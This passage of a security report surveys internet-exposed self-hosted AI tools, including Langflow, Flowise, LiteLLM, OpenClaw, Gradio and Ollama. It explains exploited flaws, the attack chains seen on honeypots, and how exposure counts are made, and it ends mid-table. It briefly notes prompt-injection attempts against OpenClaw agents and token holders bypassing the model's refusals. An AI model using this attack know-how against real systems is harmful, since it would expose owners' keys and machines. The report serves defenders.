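Langflow's purpose also makes exposure more likely. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a report by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity for the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, points out that Langflow offers a shareable test page where outsiders can use a workflow without installing the program or having an API key. An owner who wants that feature has to let strangers connect. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys found the number of exposed copies of Langflow rose 169% over nine months.

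Pellow has the same problem with Flowise, and a proxy can solve it by forwarding only the kinds of request that the chat box makes. Flowise also has an option that lets callers change parts of a workflow for a single request. The developer should leave this option off, because the proxy would let those changes through as part of a permitted request.

The proxy would also have blocked attacks on CVE-2025-59528, a Flowise flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Users connected Flowise to an MCP server by entering the connection settings as text. Flowise ran that text as JavaScript to read it, so anyone who could submit settings could run code.

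### How Langflow's flaws arose

Langflow has to run code from some people but not others. Several of its worst flaws arose where a function ran code without checking who it came from.

| Flaw | Cause | VulnCheck lists it as exploited | CISA lists it as exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A function for checking code ran part of it and required no login | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | A function for running public workflows accepted a replacement workflow from the caller | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
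| CVE-2026-5027 | The upload function let the caller choose where to save a file | 8 June 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Langflow evaluated the code of a custom component without making it safe | 24 June 2026 | Not listed |

CVE-2025-3248 was in a Langflow feature that checks whether users' Python code is valid. Langflow checked the code by having Python define the functions in it without calling them, but Python runs some parts of a function as soon as it is defined. The feature didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run code. The developers fixed this by requiring a login. Logged-in users can still run code, which Langflow allows by design.

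CVE-2026-33017 is in the Langflow function that lets people run a published workflow without logging in. A caller could supply their own version of the workflow, containing their own code, and Langflow would run it instead of the saved one. Requiring a login would break this feature, so the remedy is to accept only the caller's input and load the workflow from the server's database.

About a day after the flaw became public, Sysdig saw one attacker exploit it to copy a Langflow server's environment variables, search for databases and settings files, and read the secrets in those files.

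CVE-2026-5027 is a Langflow flaw that resembles Probllama in Ollama. In both, a file's name could contain a path to another folder. Langflow saved uploaded files to that path, so an attacker could put a file where the server would later run it and gain remote code execution.

### What VulnCheck's decoys recorded

VulnCheck set up real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as honeypots and recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit them through CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-0769. One attacker could account for many of these attempts, and the total is weak evidence of how many servers outside the honeypots were compromised. VulnCheck also sees hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet, with the largest concentration in the United States.

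Reiter and colleagues describe two of the attackers in detail, one of whom wanted credentials. VulnCheck started a decoy on 12 May 2026 with automatic login turned on, and less than eight days later the attacker had used CVE-2026-5027 to get a command line on it. Over the following days the attacker installed remote-control software and a program for collecting passwords and keys. On 30 May the collector ran for about 20 seconds and sent its results to an outside server.

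The other attacker wanted computing power. They got in on 22 April 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, a little over a year after VulnCheck first listed that flaw as exploited. They began mining cryptocurrency on 29 May and turned off the machine's audit log on 10 June, which left a gap in the record. On 23 June they used CVE-2026-0769 to plant another program, and the next day they began using the decoy to scan for other targets.

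A Langflow owner in Pellow's position might notice the second attacker because mining slows the machine down. The first attacker's collector needed only 20 seconds, and the stolen keys would keep working until the owner replaced them.

### Government lists of exploited flaws

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and US federal civilian agencies must fix the listed flaws by a deadline. Many other organisations use it to decide what to update first. An entry requires reliable evidence of exploitation, a CVE number and a clear remedy, so an unlisted flaw isn't necessarily harmless.

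CISA's catalogue is a slow and incomplete guide to exploited Langflow flaws. VulnCheck listed one before 2026 and 11 more between January and August 2026, and CISA had listed six of those 12. One of CISA's entries appeared on the same day as VulnCheck's, and another appeared 157 days later. Two of the three flaws behind the 15,000 successful attempts weren't in CISA's catalogue.

VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so the comparison favours its product. Its own list can also lag. VulnCheck dates the exploitation of CVE-2026-5027 to 8 June, 19 days after the first attacker got a command line on its decoy. Owners who wait for either list may update only after they have been attacked. Taking the editor off the public internet protects them until they update.

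Data on n8n suggests that many owners update late anyway. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 113,926 public servers running n8n, a workflow builder that stores credentials for the systems it connects. Censys could read the version on 89% of them. Judging by the version alone, 76% of those had at least one critical flaw disclosed between December 2025 and May 2026. The median server was 103 releases behind, or only about four months, because n8n releases updates so often. Two-thirds exposed n8n's own port with no proxy in front.

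Malicious add-ons can steal credentials even from an up-to-date n8n server. Hinton, citing Censys' findings, reports that in January 2026 attackers published n8n add-ons disguised as connections to real services, and that at least eight of them stole credentials while workflows ran.

### How a gateway gathers keys

Keeping the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in LiteLLM lets Pellow's developer replace a key in one place, but a thief who gets into LiteLLM can steal them all. According to Wiz, a gateway may also have permissions in its owner's cloud account and connections to internal systems through MCP.

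The owner often supplies provider keys as environment variables when starting the gateway. LiteLLM can also store them, encrypted, in its database, along with records of the virtual keys it issues to teams. The master key, which gives an administrator control of the whole gateway, may not be stored in any file. Attackers on Wiz's decoys read it from the running program's memory, which required some knowledge of how LiteLLM works.

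A LiteLLM budget limits only the requests that go through LiteLLM. If Pellow limits Flowise to $50 a month, LiteLLM will refuse requests on Flowise's virtual key once Flowise has spent that much. But a thief with the OpenAI key can send requests straight to OpenAI, and only a limit set at OpenAI will cap their spending.

Some owners also protect the gateway with a publicly known key. LiteLLM's instructions use `sk-1234` as an example master key, and people copy it. Wiz saw attackers try this key and calls it LiteLLM's default, although LiteLLM has no master key until the owner sets one. A scan that only tested whether the gateway required a key would record a server with this key as protected.

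### A LiteLLM break-in from entry to outcome

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), the Microsoft report that also covers the Kestra and RAGFlow cases, reconstructs an attack on a public LiteLLM gateway. The attack probably began with a function for testing settings.

LiteLLM can connect to MCP servers, including local ones that run as helper processes. The settings for a local server include the command that starts it. A user can test the settings before saving them, which makes LiteLLM run the command. Vulnerable versions ran any command, even one that didn't start an MCP server (CVE-2026-42271).

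The test function was meant only for users with a valid key. The second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, is in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. Every web request includes a host header, which names the site the request is for. The sender writes this header, so the server should check it, but attackers could bypass Starlette's check. In some configurations, this let people without a key get past the gateway's login and reach the test function, so the two flaws together let anyone on the internet run commands on the gateway.

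Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers came in through the public gateway. It is less definite about the two flaws, and says only that the evidence is consistent with them. A stolen or guessed key would have made the second flaw unnecessary. The later steps are better established because Microsoft recorded the commands as they ran:

| What the attackers did | What it would mean at Pellow |
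|---|---|
| Read the gateway's environment variables and sent out anything that looked like a key or password | They have the provider keys, the master key and the password to LiteLLM's database |
| Downloaded a program and disguised it as an ordinary system service | The developer could look through the running programs and miss it |
| Checked the account's privileges, the open ports and any rival mining software | They know what else runs on machine B |
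| Removed rivals' scheduled jobs and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency | Open WebUI and the chat box slow down |
| Signed in to the gateway's database and copied its records of models and virtual keys | They know which models each team uses and may have more provider keys |
| Added their own remote-login key and set their programs to restart | They can come back after Pellow updates LiteLLM |

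The database was a separate service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the attackers connected to it from the gateway with the gateway's password, much as a stranger reaches a private database through an MCP server. Encryption may not have protected the provider keys stored there, because LiteLLM normally takes the encryption key from the environment variables that the attackers had already read. The virtual keys were probably less useful, since LiteLLM stores them in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse.

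The fake settings can also look genuine. In the attacks that Wiz recorded on the same test function, the attacker's command started a cryptocurrency miner and then returned a valid MCP reply, so LiteLLM reported a successful connection. The miner deleted its files after starting and kept running in memory.

CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalogue in June 2026, and Wiz notes that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks using both flaws. The same mistake can occur in any program that tests an MCP connection by running whatever command the settings contain. The Flowise flaw was similar, except that the settings themselves ran as code.

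Updating LiteLLM would close the entry point but would not undo most of the damage. Pellow would also have to cancel its OpenAI and Anthropic keys, replace the master key, the virtual keys and the database password, and rebuild machine B, since the attackers had several ways to return. It would have to assume that the attackers had also taken the credentials of other programs on the machine.

Pellow could have avoided the attack by keeping LiteLLM private. Only Open WebUI and Flowise need the gateway, and both run on machine B, so LiteLLM doesn't need to accept connections from other machines.

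### When a failed login counts as a login

Wiz found a separate flaw, CVE-2026-59822, in LiteLLM's MCP functions, where programs can identify themselves with an access token. When LiteLLM found a token invalid, it continued with a blank user record instead of refusing the request. The record contained no restrictions, so LiteLLM allowed the caller to do everything.

A single character worked as a token, and Wiz saw attackers send one to its decoys. The effect depends on what the owner has connected to the gateway. At Pellow, Flowise calls the MCP server directly and LiteLLM has no MCP connections, so a stranger would gain little from the flaw. If a company routes all its agents' tools through the gateway, a stranger could use all of those tools.

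Programmers call this failing open. A safer design starts the user with no permissions and adds them only after the check succeeds, so an error leaves the caller with no access.

### Exposed personal agents

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, released it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and changed the name again to OpenClaw by the end of that week. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it can run shell commands, handle email and calendars, install add-ons and change its own code. To do this it needs keys to a model provider, like those Pellow's gateway holds for the firm, as well as passwords for its user's accounts and access to local files.

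Owners manage OpenClaw through a web control panel on port 18789. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz reports that Bitsight scanned the whole internet for that port daily and found more than 30,000 distinct instances between 27 January and 8 February 2026. Most were probably on rented servers, though some belonged to networks in healthcare, finance and government.

Most of those reachable instances probably required credentials. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 instances on 31 January and found that most required a token before a visitor could see or do anything. Neither company says how many would have accepted commands from an unauthenticated user.

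Cruz explains how owners ended up with public panels. OpenClaw's set-up offered a choice between listening on the local machine, on every address, or through a private network. People who wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere chose every address, and then met an error message because the panel distrusted plain HTTP connections from other machines. They had two common ways around it:

- They could turn off the check with one setting. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted a single letter.
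- They could put a reverse proxy on the same machine. As with Ollama, forwarded requests then seemed local, so OpenClaw might let strangers in without a password.

The first release under the OpenClaw name removed the option to run without a password. Bitsight found that the number of Moltbot instances kept rising after that release, and couldn't explain why people were still installing the older version.

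OpenClaw has since closed both routes, at least for owners who update. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* states that the program listens only locally by default on an ordinary machine and refuses to start on other addresses without a login. The program rejects blank passwords and the placeholders from its examples, and its security check warns about passwords shorter than 24 characters. The owner must also approve a new browser before it can use the panel from another machine. OpenClaw no longer treats requests that arrive through an unknown proxy as local.

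Inside a container, OpenClaw still listens on every address by default, for the same reason as Ollama. This exception may explain why sources disagree about the early versions. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on research by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, wrote that OpenClaw's panel listens on all network interfaces by default, while Censys described it as local by default. SecurityScorecard found 28,663 addresses with exposed panels and considered 12,812 instances vulnerable to remote code execution.

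The later counts are higher than the early ones:

| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 in total | Bitsight |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys |
| July | More than 54,000 | Censys |

Censys' own figures roughly tripled between January and March. In January, Censys searched only for pages with the two older names, so it may have missed some of the newest instances, but the name OpenClaw was only a day or two old at the time. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), the source of the March figure, presents it as a sharp fall since February because it compares Censys' count with another company's higher one. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) gives the July figure, which suggests a modest decline since March if Censys counted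 the same way both times.

Anyone who has the password to one of these panels has full control. OpenClaw warns that this is true of the shared token or password for its web API, and that a caller can't be limited to partial access. A stranger with the token can also bypass the model and its refusals. Cruz quotes the operator of an early OpenClaw decoy, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones connected directly to the control interface and tried to run commands.

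Few owners need a public panel to use OpenClaw away from home. It can usually reach chat apps through outgoing connections, so a message sent from a phone gets to an agent on a private machine. Owners who occasionally need to change settings can open the panel over a VPN.

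## Gradio and other browser interfaces

A browser interface lets people use an AI program without writing code, so a stranger who finds an open one needs only a browser to use it. A typical Gradio page runs one function its developer chose, while a Jupyter notebook runs any code the visitor types.

### From a Python function to a web page

Suppose Pellow Freight's developer writes a Python function, `suggest_code`, that takes a description of some goods, queries Ollama on the laptop for the matching customs code and returns the answer. To turn it into a web page, the developer gives Gradio the function's name and the types of input and output, both text boxes here. The command `launch()` then starts a small web server on the laptop, as Gradio's *Interface* describes.

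When a colleague enters "ceramic floor tiles", the browser sends the text to this server. Gradio converts the input into the form the function expects, runs the function and converts the result into something the browser can display. In *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits gives the example of an uploaded image, which Gradio converts into a grid of numbers before passing it to the function.

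Gradio also gives the page an API. It creates an endpoint for the function, a documentation page with sample code, and a machine-readable description of the inputs, according to Gradio's *API Page*. A stranger's program can therefore call `suggest_code` thousands of times without opening the page. By default, Gradio runs only one call to a function at a time, so the colleague would have to wait behind those calls.

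A developer can mark an endpoint "private", which removes it from the documentation and stops Gradio's own client libraries from calling it. Ordinary web requests to the endpoint still work, according to Gradio. If Pellow's developer added a private function for deleting test results, a stranger who learned its name could run it.

### What the share option does

To let the colleague in despite Gradio's local-only default, the developer can add `share=True` to the launch command. Gradio's *Share Links and Share Servers* explains what happens next:

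1. Gradio downloads a tunnel program to the laptop, unless it is already there.
2. The tunnel program opens an encrypted connection to Gradio's share server.
3. The share server creates a public address ending in gradio.live.
4. When somebody opens that address, the share server passes the request to the laptop and returns the reply.

The function still runs on the laptop, so the link works only while the laptop is on. Links expire after 72 hours, though a developer who runs their own share server can avoid the limit. More than 5,000 Gradio apps are available through share links at any given time.

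Anyone with the link can use the page unless the developer sets a password. Gradio's *Sharing Your App*, a guide to an older version, tells developers that their functions should not reveal sensitive information or make critical changes to the device. The guide's sample address has ten characters, all digits or letters from a to f. If all ten were random, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible addresses, and a stranger would need roughly 220 million guesses to find one of 5,000 live links. Strangers are more likely to get a link from a forwarded message or a notebook posted online.

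According to *Sharing demos with others*, part of a course from Gradio's developer, Hugging Face, Gradio automatically creates a public share link in Google Colab, a service for running notebooks on Google's machines. Some people therefore create a public link without asking for one.

The `auth` option adds a password login to a Gradio app. It accepts one username and password, a list of them, or a function that checks each login. A separate option connects Gradio to an outside login system. The older guide's example uses the password "pass1234", which gives little protection to anyone who copies it. A "Sign in with Hugging Face" button doesn't restrict access by itself, because visitors can ignore it and still use the app, according to a copy of Gradio's documentation hosted by Mintlify.

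### Which files a Gradio page serves

A Gradio page also gives visitors access to some of the files on the developer's machine. Gradio's *Security and File Access* divides them into three groups:

- files that the developer has marked as static, such as a logo
- files and folders that the developer has listed under `allowed_paths`, including everything in their subfolders
- files in Gradio's cache, a temporary folder

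The cache stops one visitor's results from overwriting another's, but any user of the page can open any file in it with the file's address. Gradio stores visitors' uploads there, the developer's example files, and files the function returns. It accepts a returned file only from the system's temporary folder, an allowed path, or the folder where the developer started the program. In that last folder, it skips files whose names begin with a period, because these often contain secrets.

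Pellow's developer might start the demo from a folder that also contains customs forms. Visitors can't download the forms just because they are in that folder. But if the developer writes a function that returns whichever file the visitor names, a stranger could get any of the forms. Gradio warns against writing such a function and recommends starting each app from its own folder. The developer can also list files under `blocked_paths`, which overrides the other settings.

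Visitors can also upload files, and Gradio doesn't limit their size by default. A stranger could fill the laptop's disk unless the developer sets a limit.

### Why similar flaws keep appearing

Gradio has to accept file names and web addresses from visitors, and its most persistent flaws come from failing to check them properly. One kind lets an attacker read files outside the permitted folders. The other, server-side request forgery, lets an attacker make the server fetch internal addresses, which is also possible through vLLM's image downloads.

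Both kinds appeared in a review that Hugging Face commissioned before it released Gradio 5. Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) lists 27 issues, eight of them high-severity. Six of the eight affected the server that runs each developer's page. One of these let an attacker send requests to addresses inside the owner's network and read the replies. In some very simple set-ups, another let visitors read any file on the machine.

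The other two flaws were in the sharing system, so developers could not have avoided them by making their own pages safe. The first was a mistake in the nginx settings of the server that tells each developer's machine which relay to use. It made Docker's control port reachable from the internet, and the reviewers took full control of the server. An attacker could have sent all the tunnels through their own relay and recorded visitors' uploads and conversations. The second was weak encryption between the developer's machine and the relay.

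Hugging Face fixed all the reported problems before releasing Gradio 5 on 9 October 2024, and Trail of Bits checked the fixes. Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can prove software has no vulnerabilities.

Three later flaws let strangers read files:

- In January 2025, OSV's *PYSEC-2025-118* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, reported that Gradio treated capital and small letters as different when it checked for blocked files. Windows and macOS usually treat them as the same, so a stranger could get a blocked file by changing the capitals in its name.
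- Python 3.13 changed how it classifies some Windows file paths, and Gradio's safety check relied on the old behaviour. A stranger could read files on Windows machines even if the owner had set a password, according to OSV's *GHSA-39mp-8hj3-5c49* (2026). Version 6.7.0 fixed the problem.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-49119* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the component that lets visitors browse a folder. It accepted paths that led outside the folder until version 6.16.0.

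Attackers have used at least one of these flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-28414* (2026) records that VulnCheck listed the Windows flaw as exploited on 31 May 2026, about three months after it became public. Someone reviewing only Gradio's code could easily miss this kind of flaw, because it appears only with certain versions of Python.

Flaws that let outsiders send requests to internal addresses have also recurred. Corgea's *Gradio has SSRF via Malicious `proxy_url` Injection in `gr.load()` Config Processing* describes one that affected pages developers built around somebody else's Space, an app that Hugging Face hosts. Before version 6.6.0, Gradio trusted a web address in the Space's settings, so a malicious Space could give the address of an internal system and let strangers reach it through the developer's page. In July 2026, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-59806*,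 about unchecked web addresses in the function that serves files. That flaw could expose a cloud machine's credentials, and version 6.20.0 fixed it.

Pellow's laptop has no such cloud credentials. But if the developer connects it to the company's VPN while the demo is running, a flaw like this could let a stranger reach the MCP server on machine B.

A different mistake affected the Hugging Face login button. From version 4.16.0 until 6.6.0, the test login used outside Spaces put the owner's real Hugging Face access token in the visitor's cookie, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. If the page was public, any visitor could take the token. The older guide had told developers that the button used a fake profile in these tests.

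### Open WebUI, ComfyUI and Jupyter

Gradio pages differ from one another because each developer supplies the function. The other common interfaces are more predictable:

| | Open WebUI | ComfyUI | Jupyter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Chatting with models | Generating images with workflows | Writing and running code |
| Login on a new installation | User accounts | None | A random token |
| Who can run code on the server | Some users with accounts, depending on settings and flaws | Any visitor, if a suitable add-on is present or the visitor can install one | Anyone who gets in |

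Open WebUI's accounts keep out most strangers, but an account may give its holder more power than the administrator intended. Administrators can turn off a feature that runs Python code through Jupyter. OSV's *GHSA-482j-2pq6-q5w4* (2026) reported in May that any approved user could still run code by calling the API, even with the feature turned off. At Pellow, an attacker with one employee's password might have put machine B at risk if the developer had connected Open WebUI to Jupyter.

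Another flaw that let account holders run code led to a dispute. Its finders reported it on 9 October 2025, and Open WebUI's developers closed the report the next day, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Open WebUI load_tool_module_by_id Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

Open WebUI users are also at risk if they connect to a malicious model server. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1729* (2026), such a server could run code in the user's browser and take over their account in version 0.6.33 and earlier. With a further step, the attacker could also run code on the Open WebUI server. The attack worked only if a connection feature that is off by default was enabled and the victim added the malicious server.

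ComfyUI users build image workflows from boxes called nodes, and can install add-on nodes written in Python by other people. Some add-ons accept Python code as input and run it, which is convenient on a private machine but lets any visitor run code on a public one. Snyk's *Don't Get Too Comfortable* adds that ComfyUI loads every add-on in its folder when it restarts, so a flaw that lets a stranger save a file there can also let them run code.

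In March 2026, Censys found an attacker's tools and scan results on an open server. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports what the attacker's scanner found in one pass over about 6,400 cloud addresses:

| Result | Number | Share of live ComfyUI services |
|---|---|---|
| Live ComfyUI services | 624 | 100% |
| Had ComfyUI-Manager, a program for installing add-ons | 359 | 58% |
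| Vulnerable, according to the scanner | 214 | 34% |
| Already had an add-on the attacker could use | 80 | 13% |
| Successful attacks, according to the log | 97 | 16% |

Most of the successful attacks used ComfyUI-Manager to install a malicious package that ran its code during installation. Owners who had avoided risky add-ons were therefore still vulnerable if strangers could reach the manager.

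Nearly 10% of the addresses ran ComfyUI, far more than would be expected in a random sample of cloud machines, so the attacker had probably narrowed the list beforehand. Some of the 624 were honeypots (decoys). Censys noticed that the attacker had run into many of these, and it found just over 1,000 exposed ComfyUI services after removing honeypots from its own results.

Jupyter can run code without an add-on, because that is its purpose. Aqua Security points out that it also includes a terminal for typing commands to the server. A login normally protects both, but some owners leave notebooks public without one. Gould (2025) describes a Jupyter honeypot attack that tried to download a Linux script and a Windows installer to mine cryptocurrency.

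### What the Intruder survey found

Marr reports on an Intruder survey that looked for open chat pages and workflow builders as well as model servers. The Hacker News published a shorter version of the report in May 2026 as a contributed article.

Intruder found its targets in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of HTTPS certificates and the hosts they cover. The company selected hosts whose names began with words such as "ai" or "llm", or with the names of popular self-hosted programs. This gave it just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services.

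Intruder's method misses machines that can be reached only by IP address. More than 210,000 of the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name. Owners who get a domain name and a certificate may also be more careful than average, so Intruder's survey could understate how often owners don't require a login.

| Program | Reachable | Open, by Intruder's test | Approximate share |
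|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | More than 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | More than 2,650 | 92 | 3.5% |
| Open WebUI | More than 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

These four programs account for about 20,000 of the 1 million services, or 2%. The rest include other AI tools, but a host whose name starts with "ai" could just as well run an ordinary company website, so 1 million is the number of services searched, not the number of AI services.

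Ollama servers count as open if they answered the test prompt. Marr compares the 31% with Cisco's September 2025 figure of 18% and concludes that the problem is growing, but two companies' samples are weak evidence of a trend.

The replies gave some idea of what the servers were for. One described the model as a health adviser, and another described it as connected to its owner's cloud management systems. The second reply doesn't establish that a stranger could control those systems, because Ollama doesn't run tools itself and a model can generate descriptions of connections it doesn't have.

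Marr also reported 518 models that passed requests to well-known commercial or frontier models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the connections worked, strangers could have used them at the owners' expense. Marr doesn't explain how Intruder confirmed that the models passed requests on. Their names alone wouldn't prove it, because an Ollama user can give a model any name.

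Some of the chat pages exposed other people's conversations. On one page, a user's questions about JBoss and WildFly, two programs for running business applications, suggested that the chatbot belonged to a company. Other pages contained large numbers of sexual conversations, and the software behind some of them also exposed its API keys in plain text.

The open workflow builders belonged to organisations in sectors including government, marketing and finance. One had tools for writing files and running code. Intruder didn't try to take over the server, but Marr thought an attacker probably could.

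Many hosts appeared to be new installations that nobody had finished setting up. Intruder examined some of the programs in a laboratory and found several that logged new visitors straight into an administrator's account. Others had fixed passwords in their set-up examples. Within a couple of days, the researchers also found a way to run code in one popular program.

Marr concludes that AI software was more exposed and vulnerable on average than anything else Intruder had investigated. The report gives no figures for other software, so readers can't check the comparison. Its results for AI software range from 0.2% for Open WebUI to 31% for Ollama, so a separate verdict on each program is more useful than a single one for them all.

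### Public on purpose or by accident

Many Gradio pages are public because their developers want people to try a model. Hugging Face counted more than 470,000 Gradio apps on Spaces in October 2024. Hugging Face's *Spaces as API endpoints* explains that every Gradio Space also works as an API. A stranger who calls a public Space from a program is therefore using it as intended. SciLifeLab Serve, a Swedish hosting service for life-science researchers, requires its users to publish the code and model behind each app.

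These apps run on the host's machines, so a flaw that lets an attacker read files could still expose an app's keys, but not the documents on the developer's laptop. The same flaw could expose those documents if the developer ran the app on the laptop and opened it to others through a share link.

A scan that recognises Gradio by its page title can't tell such demonstrations from interfaces exposed by mistake. The page's content and functions are a better guide. A general chatbot with a long list of models is less likely to be meant for customer support than the restricted chatbots Marr found. A page showing other people's conversations, an unfinished set-up page or an open workflow editor suggests that the exposure was accidental.

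An intentionally public page can also expose something by accident, as Pellow's chat box would if customers could reach the Flowise editor too.

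## How exposed services are counted and why the counts disagree

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from 1,139 to about 300,000. Most of the gap comes from what the researchers counted, for how long, and whether they removed decoys and old records.

### How a scan turns addresses into a count

An internet-wide scan usually has four steps:

1. Choose which addresses to contact.
2. Try one or more ports at each address to see whether anything accepts a connection.
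3. Send a request to whatever accepts, and compare the reply with known fingerprints to identify the software.
4. Test whether the service does anything for a stranger, such as listing its models or answering a prompt.

Researchers can miss real services or count false ones at every step. A scan of all IPv4 addresses would find Pellow Freight's Ollama server if it were public, but not the tunnelled demo on the developer's laptop. Censys staff explain in a paper about their scanner, *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), that most web services respond only to requests that give the right host name. Censys therefore also collects host names from certificate records and other sources.

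Nobody can scan every IPv6 address, because the addresses are 128 bits long. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* confirmed one Ollama server among 281.9 million devices, mostly routers. That result is very weak evidence of how many Ollama servers have public IPv6 addresses.

The choice of ports affects the count almost as much. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of Ollama instances on ports other than 11434. Scanning every port at every address is slow, so Censys scans about 200 common ports at every address each day and takes nine months to cover all 65,535. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys sees 97% of services on the 100 busiest ports, but only 62% of services across all ports.

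Some fingerprints are much more reliable than others. Ollama's front page shows a message that Ollama is running. vLLM's front page returns a "Not Found" message that many other Python programs also return, so the IPv6 researchers looked for a second reply that contained the name vLLM.

Cisco treated the name Uvicorn, a Python web server, as extra evidence that a machine on port 11434 was running Ollama. This evidence is weak because Ollama is written in Go and doesn't use Uvicorn. The machines showing that name were probably running a proxy, some other program, or a decoy written in Python.

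Researchers can query a search engine such as Shodan, which stores the results of earlier scans, instead of scanning the internet themselves. Cisco did this partly to avoid probing large numbers of machines. It searched Shodan for Ollama on the default port, found 1,139 servers, and sent each one a simple test prompt. Only 214 (18.8%) answered with a live model. This method can find only servers the search engine has already recorded, and those records may be out of date.

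### What Hou and colleagues counted

Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan. They searched for 15 programs using default ports, page titles and other standard text, and checked some of the results by hand. As of 20 April 2025, they had found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama.

Hou and colleagues then tested a random sample of the services running each program, large enough for a 5-point margin of error at 95% confidence. For a very large population, the usual formula gives n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384. For a smaller population of N services, the sample shrinks to n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N). They therefore sampled 384 Ollama servers and 36 of the 39 copies of Llamafile, a little-used model runner.

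The last column below applies each response rate to the number of services FOFA listed. Jan and NextChat are chat programs.

| Program | Listed | Sampled | Responded | Rate | Would respond, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 | 80.47% | 125,000 |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 60 | 16.22% | 1,600 |
| Jupyter | 24,531 | 379 | 53 | 13.98% | 3,400 |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 42 | 11.20% | 1,700 |
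| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 36 | 10.20% | 430 |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 | 2.76% | 170 |
| Jan | 28,445 | 380 | 5 | 1.32% | 370 |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 | 0.52% | 200 |
| NextChat | 25,883 | 379 | 1 | 0.26% | 70 |

Across all the programs Hou and colleagues tested, these rates imply that about 133,000 services would answer a request without a password, 94% of them Ollama servers. The total of 320,102 is the number of times FOFA recognised one of the programs, whether or not the service was open.

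The sample puts the Ollama rate within about 4 percentage points of the true figure for FOFA's listings. The Open WebUI estimate is based on two replies, so the number that would respond could be anywhere from about 20 to 700. The Intruder survey's rate of 0.2% for Open WebUI would give a number within that range.

These margins account only for sampling error, not for problems with the tests. Many Gradio pages returned a "bad request" error, which means the page was online but rejected the test request. No standard request works for every Gradio page, so 16.22% probably understates the share that a visitor could use.

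About 75% of the sampled Ollama servers responded to a request to list their models and 57% to a prompt, but only 2.3% gave their version number. Hou and colleagues suggest that owners had hardened the servers. A fault in the test is more likely, since Ollama gives its version to any caller, and an owner who hid the version would be unlikely to leave the other functions open. The study also reports that 28% responded to the delete function, but the researchers sent only harmless requests, so a response can't mean that a stranger deleted a model.

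### 6,206 services at two addresses

FOFA listed 6,206 of the services under a single domain, all served from two IP addresses. Two other domains had thousands of listings each. Hou and colleagues attribute this to automated hosting, in which a company starts many copies of the same template.

That would mean about 3,100 AI services at each address, which is hard to believe of ordinary installations. A more likely cause, described by Durumeric and colleagues, is that some machines give nearly the same reply on every port, whatever the request. These machines made up only 0.2% of the hosts in the researchers' test scan, but in scans of all 65,535 ports, the false services they produce outnumber the real ones. Some of them are probably decoys. A proxy that returns the same page for thousands of host names could also produce the listings.

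Removing all 6,206 would lower the total by only 2%. The larger problem is that a "service" can mean a machine, a port or a host name, depending on who is counting. Censys, for example, found 12,520 MCP services at only 8,758 addresses.

### Decoys and old records

In a one-day snapshot in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. More than half of them were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of the Amazon hosts had at least 49 public services. No Ollama host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, had more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots and removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

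A cut-off like this wrongly removes genuine servers that run dozens of public programs and wrongly keeps decoys that imitate only Ollama, such as the four that Elzer and colleagues ran. It still removed half of the original count. Hou and colleagues didn't report removing decoys, and Amazon hosted 88,257 (28%) of the services they counted.

Censys then asked every model on the remaining servers what its purpose and prompt were. About 1,500 servers returned an answer to at least one question. The other 86% were not necessarily protected, since some may have timed out.

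Old records inflate some counts further. Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in several search engines and checked which of the listed services were still online:

| Search engine | Services it reports | Share still online | Share left after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 100% |
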